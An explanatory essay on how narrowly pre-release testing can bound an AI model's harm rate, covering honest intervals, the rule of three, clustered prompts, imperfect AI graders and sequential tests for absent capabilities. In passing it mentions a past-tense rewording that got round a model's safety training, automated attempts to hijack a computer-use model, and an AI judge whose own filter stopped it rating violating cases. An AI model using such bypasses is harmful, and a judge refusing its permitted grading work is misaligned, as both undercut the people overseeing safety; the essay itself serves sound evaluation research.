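# How narrowly testing before release can bound the risk of an AI model

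## What an honest interval on AI risk claims

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test it. They ask it questions, set it tasks, try to talk it into misbehaving, and record what it does. The company uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. But the results are only a sample of the model's behavior, because testers see a limited number of outputs, over a limited time, on inputs they chose. The public then uses the model for months on its own inputs.

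Older safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet offer anything comparable for AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. A tester can still state a range for the risk, and how narrow that range can credibly be is partly a statistical question. Statisticians had worked out much of the answer before there were chatbots to test.

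Suppose that testers hold 10,000 conversations with a new model, looking for one specified harmful result, such as advice that would lead someone to take a dangerous dose of a common medicine. They find none, so the test is clean. After release, the model will hold 100 million conversations a month, which is plausible because Bengio and colleagues put the users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week. At that rate, the public will hold 10,000 conversations in a little over four minutes. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would leave the test clean 99 times out of 100, but would appear about 100 times a month after release.

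### Three quantities under one word

People who ask about a model's "risk" may have any of three quantities in mind, and a test bears on each of them differently.

The harm rate, $p$, is the share of uses in which the model produces the specified harmful result. In the example, a use is a conversation.

The chance of at least one harm over a whole deployment depends on $p$ and on the exposure, the number of uses $N$. If every conversation carries the same rate independently of the others, the chance is

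$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At 100 million conversations a month, a harm rate of one in 100 million gives a 63% chance of at least one harm in a month. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate has to be about one in two billion. Harms may cluster, for instance when someone posts a working trick on a forum and thousands of people copy it. For the same average rate, clustering makes a month with any harm less likely but makes the bad months worse. Multiplying the rate by the number of conversations gives a rough casualty count for harms such as bad dosage advice. If the harm is help with a pathogen that could start a pandemic, the chance of even one success may be all that matters.

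Capability is the most a model can do when someone pushes it with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It is separate from frequency, since a model may have a dangerous skill and never show it in ordinary conversation because few users ask for it and the model refuses those who do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, similarly separates ability from propensity, noting that a demonstration that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Conversely, a low harm rate among ordinary users is weak evidence about what a determined user could extract. Even testers who push hard establish only a lower bound on capability, since someone else might get more out of the model.

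### What makes an interval honest

A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value at least 95% of the time if the test were repeated many times. This guarantee is useful only if it holds whatever the truth is, within limits the tester has stated.

To put this formally, let $P$ stand for one complete possibility about the model and the inputs it meets, and let $\theta(P)$ be the quantity of interest under that possibility, such as the harm rate. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the class of all possibilities that the tester's assumptions allow. From $n$ test results the tester computes an interval $C_n$. The interval is honest at the 95% level if

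$$\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \Pr\nolimits_P\big(\theta(P)\in C_n\big)\;\ge\;0.95.$$

The symbol "inf" means that the interval must contain the truth in at least 95% of repetitions even under the possibility in the class where the method does worst. *Simple and honest confidence intervals in nonparametric regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2020) takes the term "honest" from *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression* (Li, 1989).

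The best-known interval formula in elementary statistics, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails this standard badly. After 10,000 clean conversations, the estimated harm rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the formula gives an interval from zero to zero. If the true rate is one in 100,000, testers will get this result about 90% of the time, which means the nominal 95% interval will contain the true rate less than 10% of the time.

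In the formula's defence, its coverage approaches 95% as the number of tests grows, for any fixed rate above zero. But the number of tests needed depends on the rate, which nobody knows. Genovese and Wasserman (2008), in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, point out the same weakness in guarantees that hold separately for each possible truth rather than for all of them at once. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, write that dropping the stronger requirement "appears to contradict the very definition of a confidence set".

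An honest interval's guarantee holds only if the truth lies within the stated class. The 95% describes how often the method's intervals contain the true risk, not the probability that this particular model's risk is below the upper bound. Estimating that probability also requires a view, formed before the test, about models of its kind.

### Why the hardest case governs the width

Suppose two possibilities in the class would produce nearly the same test results but have very different harm rates. If the high rate is the true one, the interval has to contain it 95% of the time. If the low rate is true, the test results will look nearly the same, so the interval will contain the high rate almost as often. It also has to contain the low rate in that case, so it must stretch from one rate to the other.

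Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, turned this argument into an inequality. For a convex class (one that also contains the blends of any two of its members) and a quantity that varies linearly across it, the expected length of the interval when $f_0$ is the truth satisfies

$$E_{f_0}[\text{length}]\;\ge\;\Big(1-\alpha-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big)\,\omega(f_0,\varepsilon).$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the promised coverage, 0.95. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far two possibilities may differ in the probability of any event in the data, to at most $\varepsilon/2$. The quantity $\omega(f_0,\varepsilon)$ is the largest difference in the quantity of interest between $f_0$ and any member of the class within that limit.

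The case $\varepsilon=0$ is the important one for AI testing. Suppose the tester's assumptions allow for a model that behaves perfectly on every kind of input in the test but fails in one deployment conversation in 1,000. A flawless model would produce the same test results. By the inequality, the interval's expected length is then at least 0.95 times one in 1,000, whatever the sample size, even if the model is flawless.

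Low's own application was estimating a smooth curve at a single point. The length of an honest interval there shrinks at a rate set by the least smoothness the analyst assumes, even if the true curve is very smooth. If the analyst assumes only a limit on the slope, halving the interval takes eight times the data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Li's result is for a region meant to capture a whole curve, and halving that region takes sixteen times the data. Genovese and Wasserman conclude that the width is set by the greatest roughness an analyst will tolerate, meaning how sharply the curve may jump between observed points. Because analysts hold such assumptions loosely and can hardly check them, they also conclude that the width is close to arbitrary. For an AI model, the counterpart of roughness is how differently the model may behave on an input that resembles one the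 testers tried.

Data narrow an honest interval when they rule out possibilities. For the harm rate on the test inputs alone, 10,000 conversations with no harmful results give an honest interval from zero to about 3 in 10,000, while 5,000 harmful results in 10,000 would give one about two percentage points wide. The first interval is shorter because a much higher rate would very probably have produced at least one harmful result. The hardest case to allow for is therefore the worst one that could plausibly have produced the observed results. To exclude such a case, the tester needs either more data or an assumption.

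Low notes that honest intervals can adjust to the data if the analyst can assume that the curve only rises or only falls. A tester might hope to make a similar assumption, such as that a model never does worse on mildly worded requests than on openly hostile ones, but that looks doubtful. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

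*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2015) shows that, for a broad family of problems, there is little to gain from replacing the assumption with a procedure that lets the data choose the smoothness. Such procedures either improve little on the worst-case interval or lose their coverage somewhere in the class. In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and Kolesár add that using a method that seems to avoid the choice still means making it implicitly. They also reanalysed a 2007 study that had found a large effect on child mortality from helping poor American counties apply for Head Start, a preschool programme. When they included the possible bias, the uncertainty was much larger than the study had reported, unless one was very optimistic about smoothness. Once an analyst commits to an explicit limit, the increase in the interval's width can be modest. In a common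 version of their problem, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.18.

Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, recall a theorem by Bahadur and Savage that no bounded honest interval for an average exists without some restriction on the data. A harm rate meets this requirement because it lies between zero and one by definition, but average damage per conversation, in money or in lives, has no such built-in limit. One conversation in a billion with a large enough loss could dominate the average and never appear in a test, so a tester who wants to bound the average damage has to assume a maximum loss per conversation.

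### What a stronger assumption costs

The econometrician Charles Manski has spent much of his career studying this trade-off. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he writes the logic of empirical inference as "assumptions + data → conclusions" and splits uncertainty into two parts. Statistical imprecision comes from having a finite sample and vanishes as the sample grows. An identification problem remains even with unlimited data, because the data are of the wrong kind to settle the question.

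His simplest example is a survey in which some people do not answer, and it carries over to AI testing with little change. Suppose that 99% of deployment conversations are of kinds that the 10,000 tests sampled in proportion, and 1% are of kinds that no tester tried. The overall harm rate is then

$$p = 0.99\,p_{\text{tried}} + 0.01\,p_{\text{untried}}.$$

The clean test puts $p_{\text{tried}}$ below about 3 in 10,000 but gives no information about $p_{\text{untried}}$. A tester who assumes nothing must allow $p_{\text{untried}}$ to be as high as one, which puts the upper bound for $p$ just above 1%, or about a million harmful conversations a month. If the tester assumes that the untried kinds are at most 100 times as dangerous as the upper bound for the tried ones, the figure falls to around 60,000. If the tester assumes that they are no more dangerous, it falls to 30,000. All three bounds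 rest on the same 10,000 conversations. A million further tests of the familiar kinds would not reduce the 1% that the untried kinds contribute to the first bound.

Manski wrote in earlier work that, with the data held fixed, stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, and strong enough ones give certainty. But under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, a conclusion becomes less believable the more an analyst assumes. Fewer people will therefore believe the 30,000 than the million, with good reason. Manski also thinks that researchers are constantly tempted to assume too much, because their colleagues reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. A company with a model ready to ship is probably tempted at least as much.

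Many researchers object that ranges built on weak assumptions are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954 but later played them down for that reason. Manski answers that a wide range is itself a finding, and that people can make sensible decisions with one. Genovese and Wasserman relax the guarantee, so that the interval sometimes has to cover only a simplified version of the truth, with isolated spikes smoothed away. This seems reasonable for many scientific curves, but it is unsuitable for AI risk, because a rare input on which an otherwise reliable model fails badly is one of those spikes.

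### The best case, and the steps from a test to the world

Tests can go wrong when, for example, questions leak into a model's training data or a developer withholds information that testers need. It is more instructive to ask what testing could show in the best case. In that case, the testers are competent, the developer cooperates fully, the sample follows the plan, the graders catch every harmful result, and the developer releases the same model that the testers saw. Any width left in the interval would then come from the limits of testing itself.

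A sound test can still fail to support the claim that people want to draw from it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares AI evaluations with laboratory experiments. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may fail in an animal even if the dish experiment was sound. Likewise, a model's success at spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols doesn't show that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

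Getting from test results to harm takes three inferences:

1. From the results to the harm rate on the test distribution, meaning the mix of inputs that the testers drew from. This is ordinary sampling, and more tests make the interval narrower.
2. From there to the rate on the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that users will actually supply. This needs a linking assumption, a stated claim about how the two mixes are related, such as the limit on the untried 1% above.
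3. From harmful outputs to harm in the world. Somebody has to act on the bad dosage advice, and a pharmacist or a relative may step in first.

Uncertainty accumulates across the three inferences. If a tester had a separate 95% interval for each, the tester could guarantee only an 85% chance that all three intervals were right.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the evaluation gap to three problems. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't measure the skill they are meant to, scores don't reliably predict behaviour in real use, and no set of tests anticipates every way a model can fail. Careful testers can fix much of the first problem, but the other two remain even in the best case, and they mostly weaken the inference from test inputs to deployment inputs. In one study the report by Bengio and colleagues cites, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points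 more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Partly for such reasons, *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) insists on monitoring after release as well as testing before it.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on how to justify safety claims, gives the example of a charity's AI agent that handles donor records and never leaks one in 10,000 trials. The charity could say that it saw no leak, that the agent passed the evaluation, that the agent will not leak in deployment, or that it cannot leak. The trials fully support the statement that the charity saw no leak. They also support the statement that the agent passed, if the charity fixed the pass mark beforehand. To say that the agent will not leak, the charity needs an assumption that links the trials to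 deployment, and even then the trials only put an upper bound on the rate of leaks and can't show that it is zero. Sampling can't show that the agent cannot leak, so for that claim the charity would need something like a permission system that keeps the records away from the agent.

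## How far clean tests bound a rare harm

For the charity's 10,000 trials without a leak, the upper bound follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the trials are independent draws from the test distribution and that the harm rate there is $p$. One trial comes out clean with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

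$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. If the true rate is above the bound, testers have less than a 5% chance of seeing a clean test, so they will seldom report a bound that is too low. This holds for every possible $p$, so the range from zero to the bound is a valid 95% confidence interval for the rate on the test distribution.

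James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented the result to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Statisticians often call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 3%.

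For 10,000 clean conversations, the formula gives the earlier bound of 0.03%, or at most 30,000 harmful conversations a month. To bring the bound on the expected number below one a month, testers would need about 300 million clean conversations, equal to three months of the model's entire public use. To hold the chance of any harm in a month to 5%, they would need about six billion. In general, showing that fewer than one harm is expected over $N$ future uses takes about $3N$ clean tests, or three times as much testing as public use.

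Many tests are not clean, and for those the general form is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. After $k$ harmful results in $n$ tests, the upper bound $\bar p$ is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

With $k=0$ only one term remains, and the equation reduces to the one above. For rare harms the bound is about $4.7/n$ after one harmful result, $6.3/n$ after two and $10.5/n$ after five. A single harmful result in 10,000 conversations raises the upper bound only from 0.030% to 0.047%, but it proves that the harm can happen. Some analysts split the 5% between the two ends of the interval, which makes the bound after a clean test about $3.7/n$.

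In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied this interval to a model's answers to one fixed prompt. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a harm rate applies only to a model with particular settings. They also found a way to raise the lower bound. A tester who can read the model's word probabilities can search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those found, and the sum can't exceed the true harm rate. This method can find harmful answers too rare to turn up in sampling. But it doesn't lower the upper bound, because there are too many possible answers to check that the rest are harmless.

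### Harms near one in a hundred

Small tests work much better when the harm is less rare. To exclude a rate of 1%, testers need only 299 clean prompts. Anthropic (2026) gave its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false information on how to vote. The company had based the requests on patterns in real use, and the model responded safely to all of them. If the requests were independent draws, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A test that finds some failures can also bound the rate. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots adapt to a user's state of mind, people rated 360 cases and found 13 safety failures. The failure rate is 3.6%, with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%, so a buyer can conclude that failures are neither negligible nor routine.

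The election result also implies a bound far below 1% over all conversations, because the 1% applies only to harmful requests. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request and that the model never produces this harm unasked. The bound over all conversations is then one in a million, or 100 harmful conversations a month in the running example. Testers who sampled ordinary conversations would have needed three million clean ones to reach the same bound. The one-in-a-million figure depends on knowing how often users make such requests and on the test requests resembling theirs.

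In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated what conclusions eight public test suites could support. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The table shows four of the suites.

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
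| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so its bound applies to wrong choices, not harmful conversations. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% standard, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Kaur thinks that people who call safety benchmarks close to worthless are overcorrecting, and the arithmetic supports Kaur's view for harms near 1%. The same arithmetic underlies Kaur's "evidential ceiling", a limit on how far a single result can shift belief about a model. At 100 million conversations a month, even the 0.14% bound allows for up to 140,000 harmful ones.

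Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer with a 500-prompt suite can therefore say that its new model's harm rate is probably below 1%, but often not whether the new model is safer than the old one.

### Prompts that resemble one another

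All these figures assume independent tests. In practice, test writers often generate many prompts from a few templates, and testers often run each prompt several times. If a model handles one version of a request safely, it will probably handle the next one safely too, so the second result adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, when they interviewed several people from the same street. Leslie Kish's standard correction, from 1965, divides the number of tests by the design effect:

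$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests in each group, and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The grouping makes no difference if $\rho$ is zero, but if $\rho$ is one, all the results in a group agree and the group counts as a single test. If the 10,000 conversations came from 1,000 scenarios with ten runs each, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the conversations count as about 5,300 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.03% to 0.057%, or 57,000 harmful conversations a month.

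A design effect raises the bound from a clean test by a larger percentage than it widens the interval around an ordinary average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which a design effect of 1.5 widens an ordinary interval by 22.5%, because the width grows with the square root of the design effect. The bound after a clean test is proportional to $1/n$, so the same design effect raises it by 50%.

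Measured values of $\rho$ for language models have often been well above 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots mention individual people, $\rho$ was 0.258 with 20 runs per prompt, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, used templates to generate about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Its $\rho$ was about 0.9 and its design effect about 40, so 45 questions on the same rule gave little more information than one. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every output as independent would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold. Only the last of these studies concerned misbehaviour, and $\rho$ for a rare harm could be quite different.

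Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the zero-event formula gives only a rough bound, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own harm rate drawn from a common distribution. For 1,000 scenarios with ten runs each and $\rho=0.1$, that model gives an upper bound of 0.043%, compared with 0.057% from the formula.

When a test finds no harmful results, testers can't estimate $\rho$ from it, because they can't see whether harmful results would have come in clumps. They have to assume a value or borrow one from other data. Alternatively, they can count each group as one test, which requires no value of $\rho$. The chance that a group contains at least one harmful result is never less than the average harm rate, however the results within the group depend on each other. The bound $3/K$, where $K$ is the number of independent groups, therefore holds for any $\rho$.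 For 1,000 scenarios it is 0.3%, or 300,000 harmful conversations a month. Testers can lower this bound by adding new scenarios, but not by repeating runs of the same ones.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make these corrections. Before releasing Claude 2 in 2023, Anthropic tested it on 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safety training), according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*. Four of the prompts drew a response that counted as harmful. Counting by prompt, Kaur calculates an interval from 0.33% to 3.09% and calls it genuinely informative. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the model card, the company's published summary of its tests, doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count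 a prompt, that number could be anything from 4 to 20. Users receive individual responses, so the missing per-response rate is closer to their risk. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from 2023 to 2025 and found only one harm rate with both an exact count and an exact total, and none with the information on clustering needed to interpret it.

Anthropic's more recent reports give some of this detail. In one test of Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios to hijack the model while it operated a computer. Anthropic reports two successes in 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%, and treats the difference from another model's five successes as noise. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.22%. But the two successes came in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in two of the 14. If those 14 were a random sample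 of the situations that attackers could exploit, the upper bound on the share of situations in which 200 attempts are enough would be about 39%. The 39% bound matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

### Misses and false alarms

Testers can't read millions of conversations, so they usually have another AI model grade the results. Suppose that the grader's detection sensitivity is $s$, meaning that it flags a share $s$ of the truly harmful results. Testers then see flags at a rate of at least $sp$, and the upper bound after a test with no flags becomes

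$$p\;\le\;\frac{3}{sn}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8, the 30,000 harmful conversations a month in the example become 37,500, and with a sensitivity of 0.5 they become 60,000. These corrections are modest, and for some graders they are negligible. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that take spoken input, compared its AI judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of the 186 that people labelled unsafe.

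$s$ may be far lower for the harm in question than for the examples used to check the grader. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three of the AI judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one judge, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by as much as twenty to one. Another judge's safety filter blocked it from rating many of the cases that contained violations, so testers who treated a missing verdict as a pass would be passing harmful outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on outputs from adversarial attacks, although such judges agree well with people on standard test sets.

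Running the same grader again adds little information. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Estimating the grader's sensitivity $s$ takes real examples of the harm, which are scarce if the harm is rare. If a grader catches all of 20 known examples, testers can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity is above 86%.

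False alarms cause a different difficulty. If the grader wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless results, the overall share of flagged results is

$$r=f+(s-f)\,p.$$

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small sample, from which the testers estimate $s$ and $f$, and the AI judge labels a large one. The testers then set a stricter pass mark to allow for the error in both estimates. The method keeps its error rate within the promised limit, and it can do better than human labelling alone if the judge is good enough. But all the practical methods Feng and colleagues compared fell well short of what testers could do if they knew $s$ and $f$ exactly.

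That shortfall is decisive for rare harms. The judge in the *SARSteer* check wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses, so $f$ is about 13.7%, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The standard error alone is more than 60 times the 0.03% that the testers in the example hope to establish, and having the same AI judge more conversations does not reduce it. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a permitted failure rate of 25%, where an error of that size matters much less.

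A simpler remedy is to have people read everything the grader flags. At that false-alarm rate, 10,000 harmless conversations would produce about 1,370 flags, which a small team can read in days. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people found that a large share of the outputs flagged by an automated judge were harmless, so the reading would be worthwhile. If every flag proves false, the bound returns to $3/(sn)$. But people who read only the flagged conversations won't find the harms that the grader missed, so for rare harms testers should prefer a grader that flags too much to one that flags too little.

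### Several harms at once

A developer usually wants to report on many kinds of harm. With a separate 95% bound for each of 20 kinds, one bound in 20 may be wrong, and a reader won't know which. For all of them to hold together with 95% confidence, the usual approach, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted 5% error among the $M$ kinds. The upper bound for each harm that the testers didn't see is then

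$$\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n}.$$

If the testers check every conversation for all 20 harms, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6, and the bound after 10,000 conversations is 0.06% for each unseen harm. For 100 harms it is only 0.076%, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of harms.

In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for rare species and genetic mutations. They proved that no method valid in all cases can in general do better than a bound of order $\ln(K/0.05)/n$, where $K$ is the number of kinds that remain unseen. They also show that replacing $M$ with $K$ in the formula loses the guarantee, because which kinds remain unseen depends on the data. If the list of possible kinds has no limit, they show that no useful bound fixed in advance can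 hold in every case. To bound harms that nobody has listed, testers therefore need some further restriction on how many such harms there are and how common they are.

Testers don't need to correct for multiple categories if none of the 10,000 conversations contained any of the 20 harms. The plain 0.03% bound then applies to the 20 taken together, and no single harm can be more common than all of them combined. Testers must correct when some harms appear and others don't, or when each harm has its own tests. Separate tests loosen the bounds much more. If a developer divides 10,000 prompts equally among 20 harms, each harm gets 500, and the bounds that hold jointly are about 1.2% each.

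The corrections multiply. If a developer tests for 20 harms and some appear, using 1,000 scenarios with ten runs each, $\rho=0.1$ and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8, the upper bound for each harm that didn't appear is about 0.14%. That is 140,000 harmful conversations a month, nearly five times the simple figure.

### Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

Developers also use repeated failures to argue that a model can't do something dangerous. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a statistical test. The tester sets a threshold $p_0$ for the model's success rate at the dangerous task and checks whether the results support concluding that the true rate is lower. With no successes in $n$ attempts, the condition is $(1-p_0)^n\le 0.05$, which is the zero-event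 bound again. The conclusion applies only to the prompts and tools the tester used.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential test, a method Abraham Wald published in 1945, to reduce the number of attempts. The tester also picks a lower, acceptable rate $p_1$ and, after each attempt, updates the ratio of how probable the results are under $p_1$ to how probable they are under $p_0$. A failed attempt multiplies the ratio by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$, which is slightly above one, and a success multiplies it by $p_1/p_0$, which is well below one. The tester stops when the ratio is large enough to conclude that the rate is below $p_0$, or small enough to give up. If the capability is absent, the sequential test takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a test of fixed size.

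Suppose, for example, that $p_0$ is 1% and $p_1$ is 0.2%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. A test of fixed size needs about 900 attempts and tolerates up to four successes. The sequential test needs about 550 on average if the true rate is 0.2%, and 366 if the model never succeeds. It can't pass a model in fewer than 299 attempts, because a rule that accepted a shorter run of failures would pass a model with a 1% success rate more than 5% of the time. The tester could make 299 attempts and require no successes, but a model with a true rate of 0.2% would fail that test 45% of the time. Sequential testing therefore reduces the average number of attempts needed to tolerate an occasional success, but doesn't lower the minimum set by the rule of three.

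Testers who want to bound a rare harm have to choose their stopping rule with that in mind. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as the data come in is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if there is nothing to find. A developer can make much the same mistake by retraining a model after each failure and testing it again until one run comes out clean. If the retraining achieves nothing and the harm rate stays at 1%, each run of 299 fresh prompts has a 5% chance of coming out clean. After 14 runs, the chance that at least one was clean is about a half.

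The methods of Zhou and colleagues stay valid however often the tester checks the results, and can sometimes determine from as few as 20 observations whether a model falls short on some sizeable group of inputs. Finding such a group proves that the model has a weakness, but a model that passes a set of deliberately hard cases may still have one. Testers who hunt for hard cases also can't apply the $3/n$ bound to the number of prompts they tried, because they chose each prompt based on earlier answers. Kaur would count an expert's hundred connected probes as a single trial, and would have a different expert start afresh for the second trial.

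Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were based on too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. Fifty attempts without a success, for instance, give an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate. To claim a rate below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

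## What prior evidence and extrapolation can add

A developer might object that these counts leave out most of what it knows. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, built filters around it, and perhaps watched earlier models behave well for years. The developer can also read the probabilities the model gives to words it didn't produce. Engineers of safety-critical software have argued since the early 1990s about how far such knowledge can replace testing.

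### Why testing could not certify flight software

The standard target for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

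They asked how much failure-free running would justify belief in such a rate. Suppose that an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and sees the software run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The software therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the assessor must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. Prior belief can make up for missing test hours, but only if it is nearly as strong as the conclusion the assessor wants to reach. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million must have believed before the test that the software had an even chance of lasting roughly a million hours.

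Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait on average more than 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also tested the popular shortcut of extrapolating from the bugs already found. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six successive repairs, and the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line. Even if this trend held exactly, extrapolation would not make the testing feasible. The program would reach the flight standard after 23 repairs, but at the predicted failure rate the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

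Chatbots are much easier to test than flight computers, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a conversation takes seconds. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after about 20 years and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for ordinary software too. This made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers is reliable. They also complained that people cited them for a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could ever establish, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000, when they had proposed no such limit. The reliability testers can establish depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence.

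Their 2011 article also points out that careful design, inspection and proof all aim to remove every fault. If they work, the failure rate is zero, but if they don't, they give little idea of what the rate is. Good practice is therefore evidence that a system may be perfect, not that it fails less than once in a million uses.

### A 90% belief that the model never does the harm

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible harm rates, and updates it on the test results. But nobody can defend a complete prior. Someone may have good reasons to be 80% confident that a rate is below one in 1,000, but hardly any for the exact shape of the remaining belief. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point this out in their study of self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical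 Systems from Operational Testing*.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, instead of inventing the full shape of the prior distribution. The method then searches all priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out the case in which the assessor states a single number, the probability $P$ that the software has no relevant fault. They proved that the worst prior puts all the remaining belief, $1-P$, on a single failure rate $q$. Applied to a model that has passed $n$ independent clean tests, their formula gives the following chance of harm on the next use:

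$$\frac{(1-P)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^n}.$$

The worst value of $q$ is close to $1/n$, where a faulty model has a fair chance of passing the tests and still does appreciable harm afterwards. If $q$ is tiny, the model could easily pass but would do little harm. At the other extreme, where a faulty model does harm every time, one clean test would prove that the model isn't faulty.

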